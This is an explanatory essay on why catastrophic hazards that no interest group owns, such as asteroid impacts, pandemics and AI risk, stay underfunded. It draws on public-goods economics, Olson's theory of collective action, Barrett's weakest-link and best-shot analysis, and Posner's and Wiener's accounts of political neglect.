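# Chronic underfunding of catastrophic hazards that no group owns

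## What it means for a catastrophic hazard to have no owner

In 2005 the US Congress directed NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids and comets at least 140 meters across within fifteen years. By April 2025 NASA estimated that it had found about 45 percent, according to its Office of Inspector General's report *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

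An orphaned hazard is one whose prevention no organized group or agency has a strong interest in funding. It is catastrophic if it could kill millions of people, and an asteroid impact is the model case. A hazard has an owner when some industry, profession or agency stands to lose enough from it, or gain enough from preventing it, to defend the prevention budget year after year. A program's constituency is an organized group that presses for the program because it gains from it. Ownership has little to do with blame or legal responsibility, so an agency can have a legal duty to address a hazard without having much of a stake in preventing it. NASA has had the legal duty to look for asteroids for two decades, yet in May 2025 a single full-time civil servant oversaw its planetary defense office, with one contractor to help.

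The similar phrase "orphan risks" already has another use. Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* (2020), a planning guide for organizations, applies it to risks that businesses tend to overlook, such as changing rules on personal data. A business that overlooks such a risk still eventually bears the consequences, so pointing it out may be enough to get someone to deal with it. An orphaned hazard may stay underfunded even when everyone knows about it.

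### Public goods and free riding

Catastrophic hazards are underfunded partly because preventing them is a public good, which means that nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use does not diminish it. Economists call the first property non-excludability and the second non-rivalry. A street light has both. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and he has no less light when she does. Deflecting an asteroid has both properties on the scale of a planet, since whoever pays for it also protects people who paid nothing, without being any less protected.

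The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses an example about a radio station that also applies to the street light. Suppose the light costs 150 dollars, and Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for it. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth buying. If they split the bill, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays, Bob comes out 100 ahead by keeping his money and only 25 ahead by chipping in. If she doesn't pay, he breaks even by keeping his money and loses 50 by buying the light himself. Either way, he does better by not paying. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they don't get the light. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding.

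Two neighbours would probably settle how much street lighting to buy by talking it over. That gets harder on a longer street, which usually ends up with too little light rather than none. If forty households benefit equally, a household buying light only for itself stops when its last dollar brings it a dollar of benefit, even though that dollar brings the whole street forty dollars of benefit. Economists call this underprovision, which means supplying less of a good than the level at which the last dollar spent brings a dollar of total benefit.

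Taxation is the long-standing way to fund public goods. Adam Smith thought the state had a duty to provide public works that benefit society greatly but could never repay a private builder, and John Stuart Mill argued the same for lighthouses. So the fact that prevention is a public good does not by itself leave a hazard without an owner. National defence is the textbook public good, yet it has plenty of advocates, including ministries, career officers and suppliers whose livelihoods depend on the budget. According to a University of Cambridge article on extreme risks, defence establishments often have frameworks and processes for deciding about such risks, while governments on most other issues fail to imagine the worst case, let alone plan for it. It is harder to explain why some public goods acquire such advocates and others don't.

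### Who organizes, and who doesn't

Somebody has to ask a government for money to get it, and asking is itself a public good. When a lobby wins a tariff, every firm in the industry benefits from the higher prices, including firms that paid no dues. The free-rider problem that taxation was supposed to solve therefore recurs in politics.

The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, worked out what follows. Many scholars of his day assumed that people with a common interest would organize to pursue it. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not do so, even if they all agree on the goal, unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. He gave three reasons why size hurts:

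- The larger the group, the smaller the share of the total benefit that goes to any one member who acts.
- It becomes less likely that one member, or a handful, will gain enough to carry the cost for the rest.
- The costs of finding the members, bargaining with them and running an organization rise.

In the smallest groups, one member may gain enough to justify doing the whole job alone. In somewhat larger groups, no member gains that much, but each notices whether the others are contributing, and they may reach a deal. In a very large group, nobody notices one missing contribution, so nobody has a selfish reason to contribute.

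Olson pointed out that a group whose members have very unequal interests in a good is more likely to get it than a group of the same size with equal interests, because a member with a great deal at stake may act even if the others don't. In a hypothetical case, a tax rule worth $100 million to ten firms is worth $10 million to each, which pays for a lot of lobbying. A prevention program worth $1 billion to 300 million people is worth a little over $3 to each, so hardly anyone has a reason to write a letter about it, even though its total value is ten times that of the tax rule.

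Olson's evidence came from mid-century American lobbying. In an official index of lobbying organizations, 825 of 1,247 represented business. Trade associations were typically tiny, and of 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But the business community as a whole is a large group, and Olson noted that it had failed to stop the growth of social-welfare legislation and progressive taxation, while single industries kept getting tariffs and tax loopholes. He contrasted these industries with taxpayers, consumers and the "multitudes with an interest in peace", who had no comparable lobby. People who would die in a global catastrophe belong on that list, because they are about as large a group as there could be.

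Large groups do sometimes organize, which Olson explained by the benefits they can withhold from non-members. The American Medical Association, for example, offered doctors journals and help with malpractice suits, and gained political power as a by-product. There is no obvious equivalent for asteroid detection. A prevention program can also gain a constituency among the firms that sell it telescopes or vaccines, but those firms are interested in sales, which may not match the size of the danger.

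Governments also tend to ignore benefits that fall outside their own territory, as Olson noted in a 1971 appendix. A catalogue of dangerous asteroids protects every country, so a government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would spend too little on it, even if those citizens lobbied hard.

Olson based his theory on self-interest. He granted that altruists might act for a group, but he considered this usually of no practical importance and said his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic or religious bodies. This is a large gap for orphaned hazards, because the theory leaves out donors who pay for prevention out of conviction. Scholars have also argued ever since about how much group size explains.

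### Hazards that nobody profits from, and hazards that somebody does

The term "neglected catastrophe" tends to cover both hazards that too few people push to reduce and hazards that some people profit from. Asteroids are in the first group. Nobody makes money from asteroids hitting the Earth, and although an asteroid survey competes with other science projects for funds, the people running those projects lose nothing when astronomers find another asteroid.

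Some AI development is different because companies expect to earn money from it. If an AI system caused a disaster, much of the harm could fall on people who had no part in the business. Economists call this a negative externality, and pollution is the standard example. Prevention may reduce somebody's profits, so it may have opponents as well as too few supporters. If the firms concerned are few and large, they are the kind of group that Olson expected to organize easily.

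The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people must contribute resources from cases in which they must refrain from something, such as polluting. Finding asteroids requires only contributions. Reducing the danger from AI could require both funding for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and limits on what companies may build or release. A company might gladly pay for the research but fight the limits. It might also support some limits if it thought a rival's accident would hurt the whole industry. Olson's argument gives reason to expect that firms in a concentrated industry can organize, but it can't be used to predict which side they will take. Whether AI risk counts as an orphaned hazard therefore depends on what the companies do.

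The two situations call for different kinds of help. A donor who funds work on AI risk might face a lobby that spends money to oppose it, which doesn't happen to a donor who buys a telescope for tracking asteroids.

### Ordering a program and paying for it

A hazard that has caught a legislature's attention can still go without money. In the United States, this can happen because Congress normally sets up and funds programs in two steps, which Saturno (2023) describes in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, written for the Congressional Research Service. An authorization is a law that sets up or directs a program but provides no money on its own. An appropriation is a law that provides the money. The Constitution does not require this separation, which comes from House and Senate rules dating from 1837 and 1850, respectively.

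Congress can appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing, even if the authorizing law calls for "not less than" a certain sum. The agency's legal duty remains, because a failure to provide enough money does not by itself repeal it. The agency also cannot move funds from its other work unless a law allows the transfer, so it can be legally required to do something it has no money to do.

The asteroid search began in roughly this position. The 2005 act, as printed in the US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2016), set a target and a deadline and required NASA to propose a budget within a year. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reported that the administration had not budgeted new funds for the goal and Congress had not approved any.

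The two steps also follow different schedules. An authorization can be permanent, but most such programs need a new appropriation every year. A legislator can vote once for protection from asteroids and take the credit, but the program's supporters must argue for its money every year against everyone else who wants it. The lack of a constituency ought to hurt most in this yearly competition.

Supplemental appropriations are a third kind of law. They add money partway through a fiscal year, typically for urgent and unanticipated needs such as natural disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process*. They can be very large and arrive quickly, but they generally come after the emergency, and a program that depends on them may have ample money one year and almost none a few years later.

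### Three yardsticks for "underfunded"

Underprovision has an exact definition, but to apply it a government would have to know what protection is worth to each person. People have reason to understate that value if their taxes depend on the answer, and they may not know it themselves if the catastrophe has never happened. Claims that a program is underfunded therefore rest on one of three substitutes, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

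One way to judge underfunding is to compare spending with a stated mandate or an official estimate of need. This is the easiest test to check, since the target and the spending are both on record. But the target may be a poor one, because legislators can pick a round number and officials can ask for what they expect to get. A missed target also shows underfunding only if lack of money caused the miss. In the asteroid case, there is good evidence that lack of money was at least a large part of the cause, since the National Research Council found that the task needed significant new equipment and that no new funding had come.

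Cost-benefit analysis is another way to judge whether a hazard is underfunded. An economist estimates how likely the hazard is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm a given program would prevent, then asks whether one more dollar would bring more than a dollar of benefit. This method comes closest to the definition of underprovision, but it also depends most heavily on guesswork, because the probabilities of unprecedented events are so uncertain.

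The last comparison is with what the same society spends on similar risks. If two hazards threaten the same number of lives in an average year and one gets twenty times as much money, the other seems underfunded. But the larger program might be wasteful, or the smaller one might already fund everything that works.

A program can fail one of these tests and pass another. If Congress orders a survey that the agency estimates will need 100 million dollars a year, then appropriates only 60 million, the survey is underfunded against its mandate. But economists might find that each dollar beyond 50 million costs more than it returns, in which case the survey gets slightly too much. It would still look neglected if the government spent 200 million on another hazard that threatens as many lives. If the agency had asked for only 60 million, the appropriation would have met the official need in full,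 but the survey could still be far too small if the economists' figure were 150 million. Under any of these tests, underfunding is chronic only if the shortfall persists from budget to budget.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

No single source of evidence covers the whole question. Economic and political theory can suggest why prevention might be underfunded and where to look, but it cannot establish that any actual program was. Laboratory games with real money test only whether people pay for shared protection when they could leave it to others, and the stakes are small and the groups tiny. Surveys and election results offer evidence on whether voters want prevention and whether politicians benefit from providing it.

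Budget records for asteroids and pandemics can be used to apply the mandate yardstick, which compares what governments spent with what they had promised. Comparing government offices helps show whether giving a hazard an official owner changes its funding, and the histories of private donors help show whether someone outside government can fill the gap.

Researchers have had to start by counting what is spent on AI safety, because the total depends on what one includes. The AI companies' own conduct is the best evidence on whether safety research already has an owner. Cost-benefit studies are needed to judge whether any of these sums is too small, in the sense that more spending would be worth its cost.

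## Economic theory: three ways in which protection adds up

Bob and Sally needed only one street light, so one willing buyer would have been enough, but some kinds of protection need everyone to contribute. Suppose each household on a small round island maintains the stretch of dike in front of its own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so no household gains by building higher than its neighbours. The economist Jack Hirshleifer used a similar example in 1983, as Arce and Sandler recount in *Transnational public goods* (2001). Until then, economists had mostly treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer compared that rule with two others and found that which rule applies affects both who pays and how much protection everyone gets.

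Let xᵢ stand for what country i contributes, and X for the level of protection that all n countries share.

- For an aggregate-effort good, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way, because a ton counts the same wherever it comes from.
- For a weakest-link good, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as on the island.
- For a best-shot good, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a cure and one of them finds it.

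Economists predict what self-interested countries will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no country could do better by changing only its own.

### Who pays

Suppose countries A, B and C are considering an asteroid survey that costs 100. One survey serves all three, so it is a best-shot good. It is worth 90 to A, 70 to B and 50 to C, or 210 in total, more than twice the cost. But A would lose 10 by buying it alone, and B and C would lose more, so nobody buys it. All three could gain by splitting the cost, but they would have to agree on the shares and trust each other to pay.

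If the survey is worth 150 to A, A gains 50 by buying it alone, and B and C get it for nothing. That may seem unfair to A, but the countries don't need a treaty to get the survey. A country will provide a best-shot good on its own if its own benefit covers the cost. Without a treaty, a hundred countries that each valued the survey at 5 would go without it, even though it would be worth 500 to them together.

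Now suppose the three countries want to eradicate a disease. Each must spend 20 on its own territory, and if one of them doesn't, the disease survives and the others have wasted their money. The benefits are again 90, 70 and 50. If C expects A and B to pay, it will pay too, because it gets 50 by spending 20. If it expects either of them to hold back, it keeps its 20. The same is true of A and B, so everyone paying is an equilibrium, and so is nobody paying. The difficulty is that each country needs to be confident that the other two will pay. Free riding isn't a problem here, because a country that holds back loses its own protection.

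If eradication is worth only 10 to C, C won't spend 20 on it, however confident it is. A and B would then lose benefits of 90 and 70. If A and B each pay 10 to cover C's share, A still has a net gain of 60 and B a net gain of 40. So rich countries can have a selfish reason to pay for disease control in poor ones.

The aggregate-effort case is the least hopeful. Suppose each unit of effort costs 1 and returns 0.4 to each of the three countries, or 1.2 in total. If each contributes 100, each gets back 120, a net gain of 20. But if A holds back while B and C contribute, A gets 80 and spends nothing. If A contributes 100 and nobody else contributes, it loses 60. A does better by holding back whatever the others do, and so do B and C. Two countries can't profitably go ahead without the third either, because each would get back only 0.8 for every unit it spent.

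Nobody contributes in this example because every unit brings the same return. When returns diminish, somebody usually contributes. Suppose the three countries share a river and expect flood losses of 90, 70 and 50. A reservoir costs 10, protects everyone and halves whatever losses remain. The first three reservoirs save A 45, 22.5 and 11.25, so A would build all three even alone. B or C alone would build only two. Since A builds three, B and C build none. A fourth reservoir would save the three countries about 13 in total, but less than 6 of that would go to A, so nobody builds it.

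Varian derived the general result in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper about computer systems that depend on several people's effort. Let X be the countries' total effort, P(X) the probability that the protection works, vᵢ the value of working protection to country i, and cᵢ the cost to that country of a unit of effort. Country i wants X to rise until vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ, where P′(X) is the extra probability from one more unit. The country with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the most effort, so it provides all of it and the rest free ride. The total is always too small because that country ignores the benefits to the others.

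Varian also found that free riding can get worse when countries choose one after another. If A could commit to building no reservoirs before B and C decided, B and C would build two between them. A would then lose 22.5 to floods and pay nothing, instead of losing 11.25 and paying 30. A would be better off, but the river would have two reservoirs instead of three. For a weakest-link good, choosing in turn helps, because once B sees that A has paid its 20, B can safely pay too, and then so can C.

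These results qualify Olson's claim that large groups do worse. In Varian's model, adding identical members to an aggregate-effort group leaves the total contribution unchanged but raises the ideal total, so the shortfall grows. In a weakest-link group of identical members, the best equilibrium matches the ideal whatever the group's size. But when costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs, and that member's effort determines the level of protection for everyone.

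Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be milder for weakest-link goods than for aggregate-effort goods, and worse for best-shot goods. Yet best-shot goods are commonly seen as the easy ones to supply. Both views can be right, depending on how much the country with the most to gain would benefit. If its own benefit covers the cost, a best-shot good is easier to supply than any other kind, but otherwise the good may not be supplied at all.

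### Between the extremes

Few global problems fit the pure weakest-link or best-shot rule, according to Arce and Sandler. They therefore studied milder versions that the economist Richard Cornes and others had proposed. For a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones still help. In pest control, for example, a farmer gains something by spraying even if the neighbour doesn't. For a better-shot good, the largest contribution matters most, but the second-largest is still useful. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin each developed a polio vaccine, for example, and the second-best effort still brought benefits.

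Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, covered the whole range with one formula:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are weights, and ρ determines how close X is to the smallest or the largest contribution. If two countries contribute 2 and 6, with weights of one half each, X is 4 when ρ is 1, which is the plain average. It is 3 when ρ is −1 and about 4.5 when ρ is 2. X approaches 2 as ρ goes to minus infinity and 6 as ρ goes to plus infinity.

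These intermediate cases aren't simply averages of the extremes, as Arce and Sandler showed with small games. In one weaker-link game, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each receives 8 and nets 4. But returns diminish quickly, so a country that cuts back to 1 unit saves 2 and loses only 1.5 in benefits. Contributions fall until one country contributes 1 unit and the other contributes nothing, with net gains of 1 and 3. In a pure weakest-link game, the countries could at least have held each other to matching contributions.

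Their better-shot game ends more favorably. One country can contribute 2 units while the other contributes nothing, for net gains of 3 and 7 respectively. If the second country adds 1 unit as a backup, the first nets 5 and the second still nets 7. Both outcomes are equilibria. Since the second country neither gains nor loses by adding the backup, a little persuasion might be enough to get it to do so.

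Hirshleifer thought that countries facing a weakest-link good would naturally settle on the best of the possible equilibria. Cornes and Hartley proved that a weaker-link good has only one equilibrium, and that as the good comes closer to a pure weakest link, this equilibrium typically settles below the best one. They added that experiments had not supported Hirshleifer's expectation.

### Barrett on global catastrophes

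Scott Barrett, an economist who has spent much of his career on environmental treaties, applied these ideas to catastrophes. He published the article *The Problem of Averting Global Catastrophe* in 2006 and the book *Why cooperate?* in 2007. The book has separate chapters on "single best efforts", "weakest links" and "aggregate efforts".

Barrett summarized the argument in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, which he wrote for Resources after the 2007 climate conference in Bali. In his example, astronomers discover a massive asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. Barrett was confident that somebody would pay to deflect it, because the stakes would be so high that a single country would gain even by doing the whole job. Only technical infeasibility could prevent it.

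Smallpox could be eradicated only if every country eliminated it. The disease was killing over a million people a year when the campaign began, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries benefited too, because eradication let them stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to contain it, smallpox might still exist. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubted that the same campaign could succeed today. His argument implies that a single failed state can put every country's protection at risk.

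Barrett considers climate change the hardest of the three because it depends on the sum of what all countries do. But aggregate-effort problems sometimes have solutions. The Montreal Protocol cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although the Kyoto Protocol failed to do the same for greenhouse gases. Barrett credited Montreal's trade sanctions, which made it expensive to stay outside the treaty. In a review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) replied that this explanation leaves out why governments wrote the two treaties so differently. Cheap substitutes existed for ozone-destroying chemicals but not for fossil fuels, and energy companies had a great deal to lose.

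Climate change may also have a threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. The United Nations' economics department lists threshold goods among eight ways that contributions can combine (UN DESA 2023). Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of three countries 50, and they can prevent it by spending 60 between them. If each pays 20, none wants to pull out, because that would bring on the catastrophe. A known threshold therefore works much like a weakest link.

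An unknown threshold is much worse. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. Each unit spent cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 0.5 to each country and 1.5 to all three. The unit costs the country that spends it 1, so no country pays, and the catastrophe is certain. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett 2016) identified circumstances in which rational players would guarantee a catastrophe that they all want to avoid. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's announcement of a seminar by Barrett, *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), attributes countries' weak promises partly to uncertainty about the threshold. Economists have since tested the idea in laboratory games.

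### Sorting the parts of each hazard

Asteroids, pandemics and AI are each too broad a category for this theory, because protection against any of them involves several tasks that add up in different ways.

| Task | Closest type of good | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey | Better shot | One capable country, preferably with others checking |
| Asteroid deflection | Best shot | One capable country |
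| Outbreak detection | Weaker link | Every country, especially those with the poorest health systems |
| Vaccine invention | Better shot | One successful team, preferably with rivals |
| Vaccine stockpiles | Aggregate effort | Each government for its own people, and donors for poorer countries |
| AI safety methods | Better shot, if developers share them | One successful research group |
| Adoption of those methods | Weakest or weaker link | Every developer of a dangerous system |
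| Restraint in AI development | Weakest link or aggregate effort | Every developer able to build such a system |

A single good survey could find most dangerous asteroids, but other observers may catch what it misses. Wiener and Hamilton (2025) write in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* that detection has been largely effective, partly because astronomers around the world pool their findings through the International Asteroid Warning Network. They also caution that the public could stop believing early warnings if astronomers keep withdrawing them. Deflection is closer to a pure best shot, since one successful mission is enough.

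In a pandemic, the country slowest to notice an outbreak determines how much of a head start the disease gets. Good laboratories elsewhere can recover some of that time, so detection is a weaker-link problem rather than a weakest-link one. A vaccine needs only one inventor, if the inventor lets others make it. Stockpiles fit the theory less well. A dose given to one person can't be given to another, and a government can keep its doses for its own citizens. Among countries, a national stockpile is therefore partly a private good, and free riding by foreigners doesn't explain why a country lets its own run down.

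If a researcher finds an inexpensive way to stop AI systems from deceiving their users, and it works on everyone's systems, that one discovery could protect the whole world. A method that works on only one company's models, or that the company keeps secret, is hardly a public good. Even a published method does nothing until developers use it. Adoption is a weakest-link problem if one careless developer could cause a global disaster, and closer to an aggregate-effort problem if the danger grows with the number of careless developers.

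Restraint means not building or not releasing something. *Why cooperate?* covers "mutual restraint" in a separate chapter from the three types of effort. The arithmetic can be the same as for adoption, but the cost is harder to cover. In the disease example, A and B could pay 20 to cover C's share, but a company that expects to earn billions from a system would want billions to give it up, and paying it might encourage others to threaten to build one. Judging by the Montreal Protocol, restraint would probably be much easier if a safe system earned about as much as a dangerous one.

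### Why would a rich country skimp on an asteroid survey?

On this theory, the United States should have paid for a thorough asteroid survey years ago, since it is rich enough to do so alone. Wiener and Hamilton point out that an asteroid is more likely to hit a large country, which gives large countries more reason to act. The sums are small for a national government. The Environmental Defense Fund (2015) cited a National Academy estimate that testing a way to deflect an asteroid would cost $2 billion to $3 billion over ten years, or at most $300 million a year. Yet two decades after Congress ordered the survey, NASA had found fewer than half of the objects it was supposed to.

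The survey may not be worth its cost to the United States alone, in which case the country is like A with a benefit of 90. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that saving civilization obviously justifies spending a few billion dollars on deflection. But it also said that an asteroid 10 kilometers across arrives only once every 50 to 100 million years, a chance of one or two in a million per century. A $3 billion program that eliminated that risk for a century would pay for itself only if an impact would cause at least $1,500 trillion in losses. Smaller asteroids strike far more often, so the case for a survey depends heavily on them. It would take a cost-benefit study to settle whether the United States' own share of the benefit is large enough.

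Even if one country would gain by paying alone, several countries might each wait for another to pay. Anomaly raised this objection to Barrett's optimism about single best efforts. Suppose the survey that costs 100 is worth 150 to A and 120 to B. Either would buy it alone if it were sure the other wouldn't, but each would rather the other bought it. If they decide at the same time without talking, then in one equilibrium each buys only with some probability. A gains 50 by buying, so it is indifferent between buying and waiting when B buys with probability 1/3, since a third of 150 is 50. B gains 20 by buying, so it is indifferent when A buys with probability 1/6. The chance that neither buys is 2/3 × 5/6, or about 56 percent.

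Waiting for Europe or China to pay is a poor explanation of what happened in the United States, because American officials ordered NASA to do the search. NASA's DART spacecraft also made the first test of deflecting an asteroid, in 2022. The European Space Agency launched its Hera mission in 2024 to study the results, and China is preparing a test of its own. This is roughly how countries should behave when the good is a better-shot one, with one country leading and others adding to its work.

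Barrett's confidence also applied to an asteroid that astronomers had already found. Voters would not need persuading that it was real, and the date of impact would be known. A survey has to be funded before then, when the most likely result is a long list of asteroids that will miss. Wiener and Hamilton use the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" to describe how people mishandle catastrophes too rare for anyone to remember. This can happen even when nobody is free riding.

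The theory also treats each country as a single decision maker that pays the 100 and receives the 150. In practice, taxpayers pay for the survey and the whole population benefits from it, but the politicians who set the budget may gain almost nothing from funding it. If the survey is worth its cost to the United States, domestic politics is the most likely reason for neglecting it.

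## Political theory: Posner and others on why governments neglect catastrophes

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge who helped found the field of law and economics, tried to explain why politicians neglect such programs. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he argued that governments were doing too little about dangers that could end civilization, including asteroid strikes, bioterrorism and abrupt climate change. *Public policy towards catastrophe*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), opens with the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004.

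Posner supposed that a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 a year. Governments could have taught coastal residents the warning signs (a tremor, then a sudden retreat of the sea), set up sirens and telephone alerts, and improved their emergency services. He thought these measures would have saved many lives, probably for less than any reasonable estimate of the average losses from tsunamis. Moving people away from the coast would have saved even more lives, but he expected it to cost more than it was worth except in the most exposed places.

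### Posner's causes of neglect

Posner's first explanation was short terms of office. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an official who serves four years has a 0.99⁴ chance, or about 96 percent, of leaving before it happens. Even over ten years, the chance of avoiding it is about 90 percent. Posner explained this confusingly, and a blogger at Knowledge Problem couldn't understand him. Posner wrote that a once-in-a-century event is "much less likely to occur in the first decade of the century than later", meaning only that there are nine later decades in which it could happen.

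Suppose a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year would cost a country $50 billion, and a warning system costing $100 million a year would halve the damage. The system would prevent $250 million of damage in an average year, so it is worth funding. Now suppose the disaster would lose an unprepared minister 20 percent of the vote but a prepared one only 10 percent. The chance of a disaster during the minister's four-year term is about 4 percent, so being prepared saves the minister 0.4 percent of the vote on average. If taking $400 million from roads and hospitals to fund the system would lose the minister 1 percent of the vote, the minister does better politically by not funding it.

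Short terms in office don't fully explain why governments neglect catastrophes, because officials who serve four years both fund and benefit from warning sirens for only those four years. Short terms matter more when most of the cost comes at the start. A sea wall that costs $5 billion and saves $250 million a year for fifty years is worth building, but only $1 billion of the savings would come in the first four years. An asteroid survey is similar, since the telescopes must be paid for first and the catalogue stays useful for decades. A minister's losses are also limited, because a minister can lose office only once, whether the disaster kills a thousand people or a million.

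The costs are also much easier to see than the benefits. *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (The Dish, 2011), published after that year's earthquake in Japan, quoted Posner's point that prevention requires either higher taxes or cuts to services that help constituents immediately. A warning system that no disaster has yet tested looks much like a waste of money. Posner accepted that politicians would take a longer view if voters did, for the sake of their children and grandchildren, but he doubted that voters would. He added in *Getting around to disaster prevention* (Maclean's) that people are more likely to put off prevention when repairing the damage afterward seems feasible.

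Posner also wrote, in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, that people everywhere tend to dismiss small probabilities, which weakens political support for precautions. Small risks can add up to large ones. About one car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in a hundred dies in traffic. Posner suggested that officials may ignore any risk below some threshold of attention, even if they understand it, because they have so many other things to deal with.

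Much of the benefit of prevention goes to people who have no say in the budget, including foreigners and people not yet born. Posner expected countries to free ride on one another, and he thought richer ones might hold back so as not to reward poorer ones for waiting. When he assessed American spending against bioterrorism, he himself left out foreign casualties because the spending was meant to protect Americans. People not yet born depend on living voters to care about them.

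Posner also gave two causes that apply to poor countries. Their governments may be too weak or corrupt to take worthwhile precautions, and even well-governed ones spend less per person on safety because their citizens have less money. Only the weak or corrupt governments are clearly failing, since a poor country that buys fewer warning sirens so that it can pay for clinics may be making a sensible choice.

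Finally, Posner blamed poor scientific understanding. In a talk reported in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he said the public had a limited grasp of how gene splicing could help terrorists. Labyrinth Books' description of his book warns against leaving catastrophes to policymakers "ignorant of science", and he wanted to reform science education and policy. Scientific ignorance probably matters more for engineered diseases than for asteroids. Posner thought asteroids were neglected even more dramatically than tsunamis, since NASA was spending only $4 million of its budget of more than $10 billion on mapping the large ones. But Congress understood the problem well enough to specify which size of asteroid to look for and what share to find.

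### Wiener and the lack of experience

In Posner's account, an official can know the odds of a catastrophe and still do nothing. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, emphasized that societies get no chance to learn from rare catastrophes. His phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" goes back at least to a 2005 review of Posner's book, and he developed the idea in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more of it. People notice when fish become scarce and prices rise, and they often agree on limits before the fish run out, but an asteroid gives no such gradual warning.

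Wiener gave psychological reasons for the neglect as well as a legal one. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and nobody remembers an asteroid destroying a city. He called this the unavailability heuristic. He also pointed to mass numbing, where concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

The legal reason is that liability law deters catastrophic accidents too weakly. A company with $1 billion in assets can lose at most $1 billion in court, even if its accident does $100 billion of harm, and nobody can sue if the accident kills everyone. Lipsitch (2016) also found that limited liability and competition can make it rational to treat unpredictable risks as smaller than they are, and argued that some of these incentives affect governments too. Zeckhauser's *Economics of Catastrophes* (1996) notes that neither insurance nor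 liability would have worked against nuclear war. None of this applies to asteroids, which nobody causes, but it could matter a great deal for laboratory accidents and AI.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AI in *Dark Speculation*. They describe the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They think it is especially serious for advanced AI systems because analysts haven't thought of many of the ways such systems could cause a catastrophe.

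If Wiener is right, governments will handle moderately rare disasters fairly well and extremely rare ones badly. The Indian Ocean tsunami falls somewhere in between. Tsunamis are common, as Posner noted, but few people living on those coasts could remember one that large. Wiener also expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about familiar dangers. Evidence that ordinary people worry more than astronomers do about asteroids would count against his account.

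### The Paradox of Doom

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner looked at a different kind of impatience. People care less about the future partly because they might not live to see it. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner ask how this changes when everyone might die at once. Their basic model has three assumptions:

- In each period, humanity goes extinct with a constant probability M.
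- While humanity survives, each person dies with a constant probability m, regardless of age, and the birth rate is a constant b.
- People have no other reason to prefer the present to the future.

A selfish person can enjoy something t periods from now only if they are still alive then. The chance of that is (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ, so this is the weight they give to that period. When they die, they don't care whether everyone else dies too.

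Someone who cares equally about every member of a family line gives period t a weight of (1 − M)ᵗ[(1 + b)(1 − m)]ᵗ. The term in square brackets is the factor by which the family grows or shrinks each period. If births replace deaths, it equals 1 and the weight is just (1 − M)ᵗ. Individual deaths then don't reduce the weight, because descendants will be there to enjoy the future, but the risk of extinction still does, because extinction leaves no descendants.

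If M is 0.1 percent a year, such a family gives the world fifty years from now 95 percent of the weight it gives the present. If M rises to 1 percent, the weight drops to 61 percent, and an investment that costs 70 now and returns 100 in fifty years is no longer worth making. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, unless people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk.

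That exception is large, since hardly anyone would pay for prevention they expected to fail. The model also treats M as fixed, so nobody in it chooses how much to spend on prevention. But the value of reducing M is easy to calculate. If each year is as good as the present one, the expected future is worth 1/M years, which is 100 years when M is 1 percent and 1,000 years when it is 0.1 percent. Permanently halving the risk doubles these figures, adding 100 years in the dangerous world and 1,000 in the safer one, so to that extent the paradox holds even when prevention works.

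The paradox doesn't hold for someone who starts out believing that there is no risk, because that person has no reason to pay for prevention. Convincing them that the risk is 0.1 percent can only strengthen their incentive. Growiec and Prettner write that governments currently act as if M were about zero. If so, the paradox can't explain why governments neglect extinction risk now, though it might become a problem once they take the danger seriously.

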